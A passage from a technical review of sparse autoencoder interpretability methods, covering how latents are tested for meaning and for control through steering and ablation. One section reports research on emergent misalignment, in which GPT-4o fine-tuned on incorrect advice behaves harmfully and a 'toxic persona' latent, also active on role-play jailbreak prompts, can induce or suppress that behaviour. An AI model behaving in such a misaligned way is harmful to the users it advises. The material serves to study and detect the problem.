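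They then compared SAE latents with the original dimensions of the image model CLIP. Even in an SAE no wider than CLIP's layer, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original dimensions. This suggests that sparsity itself helps, not just having more latents.

However, part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated. An ordinary dimension usually has some value on every image, so after rescaling, almost every pair of images counts, and the score is close to the average similarity of random images. The best original dimension in each layer scored only 0.01. In contrast, a latent that is active on just two nearly identical images scores almost 1. A latent's score should therefore be reported with the number of images that activate it.

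Allowing fewer active latents generally raised the scores but reduced the variance the SAE explained, from 74.9% with 50 active latents to 31.3% with one. A very sparse code can also mix correlated factors, and the score may not show this because images of things that usually appear together tend to look alike.

### Probing for a known factor

When labels exist, a latent can serve as a simple classifier. The researcher chooses the best latent and an activation threshold on one half of the labelled data, then measures precision, recall and F1 on the other half. Chanin and colleagues judged the "starts with S" latent by its F1 score.

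The result depends on what else is in the data. On a set of parrots and cats, the latent in the example would have perfect precision, because the set has no fire engines, which also activate it. A high F1 score shows that the latent detects the factor in that dataset, but it may still detect other things. A low score can mean that the factor is split between several latents.

### Controls for a claim about meaning

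A latent can do well on all these tests even though its label is wrong. Each of the following alternatives needs its own control:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The pattern comes from the data, and the network learned nothing | Repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights |
| The latent is an accident of one training run | Train again with other seeds |
| The latent is the best match among thousands by luck | Correct for the number of latents tested, and confirm on new data |
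| The latent responds to a word or style that accompanies the factor | Add the word where the factor is absent, and rephrase inputs where it is present |
| A simpler detector works as well | Score keywords, neurons and a trained classifier on the same data |

### A network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had used a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against an explicit alternative.

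Heap and colleagues ran this test on SAEs. They prepared several versions of each of a range of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that matched the original weights in mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings but randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, which removed any consistent link between words and activations.

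They trained TopK SAEs on all these versions and scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was clearer in the smaller models and in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues.

Random networks may do so well because text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most positions, and even a random network gives it a fairly consistent activation. An SAE can assign a latent to a word such as "river", and "the word 'river'" then accurately describes that latent. Heap and colleagues accept that such latents may correctly describe the little a random network does.

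Token entropy, which is lower for latents that respond to a narrower range of tokens, did distinguish trained from randomised models. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract factors. In randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Since random networks also produce units with narrow token preferences, this weakens one argument for the TopK language models of Takahashi and colleagues, who took low token entropy as a sign of readable units.

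The difference between the trained and random networks' scores is therefore more informative than either score alone. For a sparse adapter, a comparable control would be an adapter trained on shuffled answers. The size of the difference may depend on the subject. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

### Agreement between training runs

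In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents also appeared when the starting weights were different. They saw the same problem across three language models, several layers and several SAE designs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an SAE can function well without learning reproducible latents.

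A simple way to check whether two SAE training runs found the same latents is to match each latent in one SAE to the latent in the other whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity, then count the matches above a threshold set in advance. The count needs a baseline from random directions, because the best of 131,000 comparisons will have fairly high similarity by chance. A general latent in one run may also correspond to two specific latents in the other, which this method counts as a mismatch even though both runs found the factor.

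ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This favours L1, which otherwise compares badly with newer penalties. A latent that recurs across seeds is not an accident of one training run, but it can still mix several factors. When L0 is too low, mixing correlated factors reduces the reconstruction error, so training favours the mixture in every run.

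Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the model's factors. A latent that appears in only one of five runs may still be useful for exploration, but it is a poor basis for a claim about how the model works.

### Lucky matches among thousands of latents

If none of an SAE's 32,768 latents has anything to do with sentiment, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will still flag about 328 of them. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial variable that imitates a latent's correlations with the other latents but has no link of its own to the labels. The method has four steps:

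1. Generate a knockoff for each latent.
2. Train a classifier on the latents and knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, compute $W$, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -\tau\}}{\#\{W \ge \tau\}} \le 0.1$$

and keep the latents with $W \ge \tau$.

A latent with no link to the labels is as likely to score lower than its knockoff as higher. The number of latents that clearly score lower therefore estimates how many of the higher scores are due to chance, and the limit of 0.1 keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

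Enkhbayar applied this test to sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Of the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, 129 passed. With 129 passing, the rule allows at most 11 latents to lose by the same margin.

The paper goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, because a latent for place names may have exactly one meaning and have nothing to do with sentiment. The method can also reject a latent because it repeats information from others. Passing doesn't establish that a latent has one meaning either, since seven of the ten strongest latents were active on more than half of the inputs. The 10% guarantee depends on treating the latents as Gaussian, a rough approximation for values that are often exactly zero.

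### Latents that seem to represent reasoning

A latent may also track something that merely accompanies the factor. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in latents that appear to represent reasoning. The usual way to find them is to compare texts that contain written-out reasoning with other texts and pick the latents whose activity differs most. But written reasoning also contains more words like "wait" and "therefore", so the latents might respond to those words.

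They chose the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each candidate, they identified the words and short phrases that activated it most, then inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. This significantly increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were weak. In the three main models, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed a large effect.

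A weak effect isn't strong evidence against a latent having one meaning. Words like "therefore" make it more likely that a text contains reasoning, so a latent for reasoning might reasonably respond to them a little. The large effects are harder to explain this way, since the surrounding text contained no reasoning.

Ma and colleagues subjected candidates that passed this test to a harder one. The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

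- Text without reasoning that should activate the latent. It counted if the activation was above half of the latent's maximum on real reasoning.
- Paraphrases of reasoning that should leave the latent inactive. They counted if the activation was below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind. None of the 248 latents tested qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

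This is a very demanding test, because Gemini could adjust its examples after each round and needed only a few successes. A latent that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly might fail too. It would help to run latents with well-established meanings, such as the one for Arabic script, through the same procedure and see how many pass. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for reasoning that takes a page.

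The results don't rule out reasoning factors elsewhere in the model. Ma and colleagues point out that a latent could mix reasoning with its verbal cues, or that many latents could represent reasoning jointly. But their tests show that a large difference in a latent's activity between two sets of texts is not enough to label it.

### Why sparsity can favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. They model the activations on a reasoning text as

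$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a constant cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It spreads randomly over $k - 1$ other directions, and its average squared length is 1. They assume a perfect decoder with one latent for each of the $k$ directions, so any loss comes from the L1 penalty and not from poor training.

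Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The penalty subtracts 0.2 from the size of every latent and sets any latent smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue's latent falls from 1 to 0.8, which preserves 64% of the cue's squared length. If the varying part occupies four directions, its latents have a typical size of 0.5, and about half of its squared length remains. If it occupies 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, and about 1% remains.

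Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving part shrinks at least exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they prove a similar result for TopK. A sparse code therefore tends to keep a simple cue and lose a varied process, even when both contribute equally to the activations.

The argument depends on the process varying in all directions at once. If reasoning consists of a few recurring steps, such as checking a result or trying another case, each step could have its own latent. A label for one of those steps would be more likely to pass these tests than the label "reasoning".

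### Comparison with simple detectors

A classifier trained directly on the activations shows how detectable a factor is. If the classifier detects the factor but the best latent doesn't, the activations contain the factor but the SAE hasn't isolated it. This happened with first letters in the spelling task.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison across many datasets. Arora and colleagues cite it as evidence that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries such as SAEs. An ordinary probe is the better first choice for someone who has labels and only wants to detect a known factor.

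Peng and colleagues give the best reply, arguing that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. A probe needs labels, so somebody must already have thought of the factor. An SAE can suggest a factor that nobody was looking for, such as a pattern in a dataset. But there are no existing labels for testing a surprising latent, so the researcher has to collect new examples before trusting an interpretation of it.

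Ordinary neurons can also serve as detectors without labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on the passages that activated them, automated descriptions of them, and their effects on the model's output. These neurons generally recognised harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

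### Whether ordinary neurons make the penalty unnecessary

An SAE's sparsity penalty may add little if a model's own neurons are readable. Recent studies that support this idea measured different things, and not all measured whether a neuron has one meaning.

Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. When they kept about 200 neurons and replaced all the others with their average values, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. Replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of that preference.

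The set of 200 neurons was about as compact as the best sets of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the output of each MLP block, where the values of many neurons are already mixed together. Sets taken from that output were about 100 times larger. Neurons are therefore a good basis for tracing a behaviour, but a set of 200 can work well even if some of the neurons have several meanings.

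Cammarata addressed meaning more directly, estimating that roughly 90% of neurons had one main function. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one function.

"One main function" is also a looser standard than "monosemantic". Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection between these inputs explains how the neuron developed, but anyone using it as a detector still has to deal with several kinds of input.

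Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs, such as the "John" neuron, can still do well by this measure. The finding is therefore more relevant to predicting a neuron's effects than to inferring something about the input from its activity.

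Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model that routes each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description alone repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They also found some neurons that do have more than one meaning.

inneratom-ai suggests that routing can make neurons look more selective than they are, because each neuron sees only the tokens sent to its expert. In two other models of this type, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. It hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

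It now makes sense to try neurons first when describing the MLP blocks of a trained language model. They need no further training, leave no reconstruction error, and don't change with an SAE's random seed. These advantages don't extend to the residual stream or to an ordinary LoRA adapter.

The neuron studies also describe existing models, so they don't show whether a penalty would have made those models more readable. The most direct evidence is still the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, in which capping the number of active neurons made neurons easier to describe at the same width. Their models were tiny, and the benefit may be smaller in a large modern model. But readable neurons don't help much if there are too many to read. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal, and a penalty could at least reduce that number.

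## Testing whether a latent controls one behaviour

A latent can have a clear meaning and still have little influence on what the model does. To test its influence, researchers change the latent's value while the model runs, by steering or ablation, and compare the result with the model's normal output.

### How to run the test

An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so feeding it to the model would alter the output even if nobody touched a latent. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by adding the SAE's reconstruction error back in after editing the code. If latent $i$ moves from $z_i$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, everything else cancels and the activations become

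$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\, d_i$$

Fixing a latent at 10 when its value is 2 adds 8 times its decoder direction $d_i$ to the model's activation, and ablating it subtracts 2 times $d_i$. A simpler variant adds the same multiple of $d_i$ at every token, whatever the latent's value.

Ablation shows whether the model relies on a latent, but it has no effect on inputs where the latent is off. It can also miss a latent that matters if other latents represent the same factor, as with the several latents for Arabic script. Steering shows whether a latent can cause a behaviour, but often the behaviour appears only at values the latent never takes in normal use.

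A fair test has five steps:

1. Choose the latent from its activity or its description, and write down the expected change before steering with it.
2. Raise the latent on prompts that don't call for the behaviour, and set it to zero on prompts that do.
3. Tune the strength on one set of prompts and report the results on another.
4. Measure the intended change, the fluency of the text and the model's performance on unrelated tasks.
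5. Repeat the procedure with random latents, adding vectors of the same length, and with a simple direction computed from labelled examples.

Choosing the latent in advance guards against lucky results. If someone steers with 1,000 latents and reports the best, its measured effect is probably too high, and only a test on fresh prompts can correct this. Random latents are needed as a control because any large enough vector disturbs a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a matched random control mandatory, since under superposition even unrelated directions can overlap with the relevant one.

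### Why detecting a factor isn't producing it

A latent's encoder detects the factor, but the latent can affect the output only through its decoder direction. Reconstruction training makes that direction useful for rebuilding the layer's activations. It doesn't ensure that later layers turn it into a particular behaviour.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they raise the latent sharply on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

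$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One study scored 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both.

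One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. A latent in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, but higher strength again led to endless repetition.

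The "primary" latent did affect the output. Raising it seems to act like inserting the word "primary" into the prompt, and "school" is a natural continuation. The expected behaviour therefore matters, because a latent that represents a word already read should change what comes next but needn't produce that word again.

### Experiments where steering worked

Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to images of it. When they fixed this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

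Their experiments with code are more informative because the right answer is known. One latent was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on a misspelled word in English prose. This alone doesn't establish control, as the researchers point out, so they steered with it:

- At three times its maximum, with correct code in the prompt, the model invented an error message.
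- At minus five times its maximum, with faulty code in the prompt, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.
- With a marker for a new line of code added to that prompt, the model rewrote the code without the bug, though this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

Another latent is active on functions that perform addition. Fixing this latent at five times its maximum activation made the model output 3 as the return value of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and generate an explanation that the function adds its inputs.

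The researchers had interpreted these latents from their activations before steering with them, so each result confirmed a prediction. But the results are single examples from latents chosen for their clear meaning, so they don't show how often steering works. The researchers also set the latents to values far outside their normal range.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched more systematically for latents that could explain emergent misalignment. This is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, to behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then looked for these latents using an SAE from the model's middle layer with 2.1 million latents.

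They first ranked the latents by how much their average activity on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one. For the strongest, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of responses were incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

The most effective latent was a "toxic persona" latent, which is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a role. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Choosing the ten most effective latents from 1,000 candidates exaggerates their effect on the original model. The suppression is stronger evidence because it is an effect in the opposite direction, and Wang and colleagues found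 it in several fine-tuned models.

The latent also seems useful for detecting misalignment. Its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and it rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. A second ranking of the latents, using only the fine-tuning data, tested whether the search needed prompts that reveal the problem. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the top 100.

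The steering results are good evidence that a latent can control behaviour, but the behaviour is broad and no single latent controls all of it. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed quite the same mixture of bad behaviours as steering with any one latent produced.

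Later work supports the main result in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones close to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* improves the design by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, so they are less likely to merely describe the result of fine-tuning.

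### Comparison with prompts and simple directions

Showing that steering has an effect is easier than showing that it is a good way to get that effect. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with other methods on 500 concepts per layer, in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using five instructions and measured the score on five others.

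The simplest competing method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The table also shows how well each method detects the concept, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
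| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent whose label matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Any response without a zero rating has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six responses scored above zero on all three measures. The table also shows that choosing latents by how well they detect the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was almost the best at detection but the worst at steering.

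Two features of the test put SAEs at a disadvantage. Instruction-tuned models have been trained to follow prompts, so prompting is a hard baseline to beat. The concepts also came from automatic descriptions of the latents, so a latent with a wrong description fails even if it controls something else well. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the result. Difference-in-means doesn't have this problem, because it computes its direction from examples of the stated concept.

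Side effects were already a concern when Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up the Golden Gate experiments by testing whether steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. In one test from the appendix (Durmus et al., 2024), the model completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" while the researchers varied a latent labelled "gender bias awareness". Its choice of "he" or "she" showed whether it assumed the nurse's gender. Without steering, its completions included both pronouns.

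O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) write in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that the Anthropic study found steering reduced bias but made the model perform worse. They reached similar conclusions in their own work on refusals. In AxBench, a stronger intervention always lowered the instruction-following rating, whichever steering method the researchers used.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

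Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly on AxBench partly because the test included many latents that were never suited to steering. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with high output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
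| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered latents came close to LoRA in layer 20 and beat every other method of steering by a direction in layer 31. But the filter doesn't account for all of the improvement, because three quarters of the improvement in layer 31 also appeared in the repeat without a filter. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain that part.

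The filter also makes the comparison uneven, because the filtered average covers only concepts whose latent passed, while LoRA and prompting were scored on every concept. The result is useful to someone who can pick from many latents, but less useful to someone who needs one particular concept. In a separate experiment, removing the same number of latents at random didn't help, so the output score identifies latents that steer better.

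Selecting latents by output score allows a fair test as long as the selection prompts differ from the evaluation prompts. Computing the score takes little compute, with only one run of the model per latent. But the score only measures effects on specific tokens, so it may miss a latent that controls something like tone or caution.

Better labels may help as much as better selection. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by how often each latent was active in posts with and without the tag, removed latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. For several of the site's forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting.

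Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. This partly conflicts with Arad and colleagues' claim that activations are weak evidence of whether a latent will steer. One explanation is that an unusually close match to a human label is better evidence of this than an automatic description. Tags are also simpler concepts, and prompting scored higher with them too, so part of the gain may come from an easier task. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

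Researchers can also use the SAE's weights to help predict how a latent will steer, without running the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the closeness of a latent's decoder direction to its neighbours partly predicts how much steering the latent needs, with a rank correlation of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, closeness predicted whether a latent could steer at all, but not how strongly it had to be raised. The relationship was weaker in deep layers.

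A factor may also be split across several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. Latents with directions similar to a trained probe's tended to steer about equally well, so including them may improve the selection.

### Readable and steerable latents in a vision model

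Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues measured both properties for all 65,536 latents of one SAE in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (CVPR 2026). The SAE was for CLIP, the image encoder that supplies the visual input to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

Their interpretability score comes from a tool that compares each latent's activity across many images with a list of 1,197 visual concepts, picks the best match and reports how close it is. To measure steerability, they show LLaVA a blank white image and ask for one word describing what it contains. They fix the latent at a high value while the model answers, then measure how close the answer's meaning is to the latent's concept. A latent labelled "dishwasher" produced the answer "Dishwasher", while one labelled "rubble" produced "Shadow".

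| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8% of the latents scored high on both interpretability and steerability. "High" here means above average, so this share is a poor measure of how many latents are good enough to use. Interpretability predicts steerability only weakly. About 39% of latents are above average in interpretability and 44% in steerability, so if the two were unrelated, 17% would be above average in both, which is close to the actual figure. Of the latents with above-average interpretability, 49% are also above average in steerability, compared with 41% of the others.

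The SAE also lacked latents for many concepts that a user might want. Although it was trained on the ImageNet image collection, it had none for 27% of the concepts in one ImageNet-related list and 45% in another.

To address both problems, Kulkarni and colleagues add up the two scores for each latent, delete the latents with the lowest totals and freeze the rest. They train a small set of new latents alongside the frozen ones, assigning each new latent to a concept from the user's list. The training aims to restore the reconstruction quality lost by deleting latents, to make the new latents agree with CLIP's own classification of the images, and to make their effects recoverable from the steered activations. Across LLaVA models and an image generator, interpretability rose by 32.1% on average and steerability by 14.5%.

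Some of this gain comes from deleting the lowest-scoring latents, which raises the average even if no remaining latent gets better. The new latents are the more substantial contribution because they cover concepts that the SAE had missed.

### A weight penalty that improves steering

An intervention on training can test the link between readability and control more directly. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a small L2 penalty on the SAE's weights to the usual loss:

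$$\lambda_w \left( \|W_e\|^2 + \|W_d\|^2 \right)$$

Because their decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, only the encoder feels the penalty.

They trained TopK SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M, with and without the penalty, and sampled 300 working latents from each. They used a language model to describe each latent. For each latent with a valid description, they added five times its decoder direction while Pythia continued three prompts. A judge compared the steered and unsteered texts, and steering counted as successful if the steered text was more closely related to the description.

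The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty, while the distribution of automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. But this doubling applies only to latents with valid descriptions, which excludes 115 of the 300 latents in the penalised SAE. If all 115 were counted as failures, the success rate would be 8.0%.

The penalty also caused about 90% of the latents to collapse, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn much the same latents. The penalised SAE probably contains fewer steerable latents in total, but they make up a larger share, so they are easier to find. About 35% of the remaining latents recurred across training runs with different seeds, compared with less than 2% without the penalty.

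The penalty changed the steering success rate but not the interpretability scores, which shows that a latent's readability is distinct from its usefulness for control. The penalty also raised the correlation between a latent's interpretability score and its steering success from 0.06, which could be chance, to 0.14. That link is real but too weak to justify using interpretability scores to decide which latents to trust as controls.

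### Why successful steering doesn't identify the factor

Suppose that a latent passes every step of the test. It controls the behaviour, but its direction may still not be the one that the model uses to represent the factor. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For a small intervention, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the model's output scores $o$ approximately by

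$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each activation. If some vector $u$ has no effect on the output, so that $Ju = 0$, then $v$ and $v + u$ produce the same result. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two activations, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer equally well, although they are almost 80 degrees apart.

Researchers tested whether a steering direction keeps its effect when random perpendicular vectors are added to it. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means direction, added the random vectors, and rated the steered texts with automatic classifiers. The ratings changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Texts steered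 with directions from two methods also received similar ratings, even though some of the directions pointed partly opposite ways.

The argument is sound, but these experiments show less than the theory claims. The classifiers give each text a single score, so quite different texts can receive the same rating. Adding the perpendicular vector did affect the model, often changing its raw output scores nearly as much as steering had. For formality in Qwen, steering moved these scores by 43.7 and the perpendicular vector moved them by 40.9.

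Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the extra vector changed the scores less than switching to a random direction of the same length did. For Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times the size of the second. Geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, because the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length. The ratios for Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence that the model is less sensitive to some directions.

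Steering along different directions can produce the same score. For example, each of the ten persona latents raised misalignment in its own way. Claiming that a latent represents a factor therefore also requires evidence that doesn't depend on steering, such as how active the latent is on inputs with and without the factor. An SAE latent has an advantage here because training didn't fit its direction to the behaviour. Whether sparsity makes steering directions identifiable remains untested.

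### Small sets of internal variables

A behaviour that no single latent controls may still depend on a small set of latents. Masiak and colleagues showed this for a backdoor planted in an adapter. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) examines sets of attention heads and other components, rather than SAE latents, in ordinary models. Each intervention adds chosen directions at up to eight places in the model.

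The tasks include naming the right person at the end of a sentence and answering multiple-choice questions. In each, the intervention should make the model's scores on an altered prompt match its scores on the original. An error of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no improvement. On the sentence task, the better of Zhang's two selection methods left an error of 0.20, compared with 0.75 for random sets of the same size. On humanities and science questions, it left errors of 0.15 and 0.06, while random sets raised the error to about 1.2. These figures compare chosen sets with random ones, so they don't measure how much a single variable could have reduced the error.

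These results also come from the same examples that the method used to choose the sets. On new questions, intervening at the chosen places recovered about 99% of the intended change when Zhang refitted the strengths using the desired answers, but about 2% when Zhang kept both the places and the strengths fixed. A practical control can't rely on this refitting, because it has to work without knowing the answer in advance.

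The interventions had large side effects. Zhang measured how much they changed the model's predictions on 32 unrelated prompts. For the multiple-choice tasks, the average change was between 0.11 and 0.58, far above the passing limit of 0.001. The selection methods didn't penalise side effects in these experiments, so adding a penalty might improve the results.

One successful measurement is not enough, because a smooth response to intervention strength can be the easiest part of the test to pass. For refusals, strengthening the intervention consistently moved the model's score in the intended direction in all 48 series of measurements. But no intervention reached the target, and reversing one never restored the original behaviour.

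## Using labels to fix what a latent stands for

You can only test the latent for a factor if the SAE has learned such a latent. A sparsity penalty favours factors that make the code sparse, and these may not include the ones a user cares about. Kulkarni and colleagues added latents for missing concepts to an SAE that was already trained. Other researchers use labels during training to decide in advance which latent will stand for which factor.

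Deciding in advance which latents stand for a concept could also make removing that concept more reliable. The post *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes a hypothetical case in which someone finds latents that make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppressing those latents reduces such talk, but the model may still be able to represent the bridge with other latents that the search missed.

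### Guided SAEs

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve one latent for each labelled concept and leave the other latents free. They trained TopK SAEs on Llama 3 8B with 24,576 latents, of which 2,048 could be active, so the code was much denser than usual. A sigmoid function keeps each latent between 0 and 1. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the average, over the reserved latents, of

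$$-\left[\, y \ln f + (1-y)\ln(1-f) \,\right]$$

where $f$ is the latent's value and $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. When the concept is present, a latent at 0.9 adds about 0.11 and a latent at 0.2 adds 1.61. The published formula applies the sigmoid after TopK, which would turn every discarded zero into 0.5, so the code is sparse only if the software keeps those zeros.

The labels cover toxic text, Shakespearean English and 24 kinds of personal data, such as names and phone numbers. The personal-data labels mark individual words, but the others apply to a whole text, so every word in a toxic text is labelled toxic, even "the". Härle and colleagues expect these labelling errors to average out over many texts.

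They also propose a Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which measures how far a concept is confined to one latent. It relies on simple classifiers, for which guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5:

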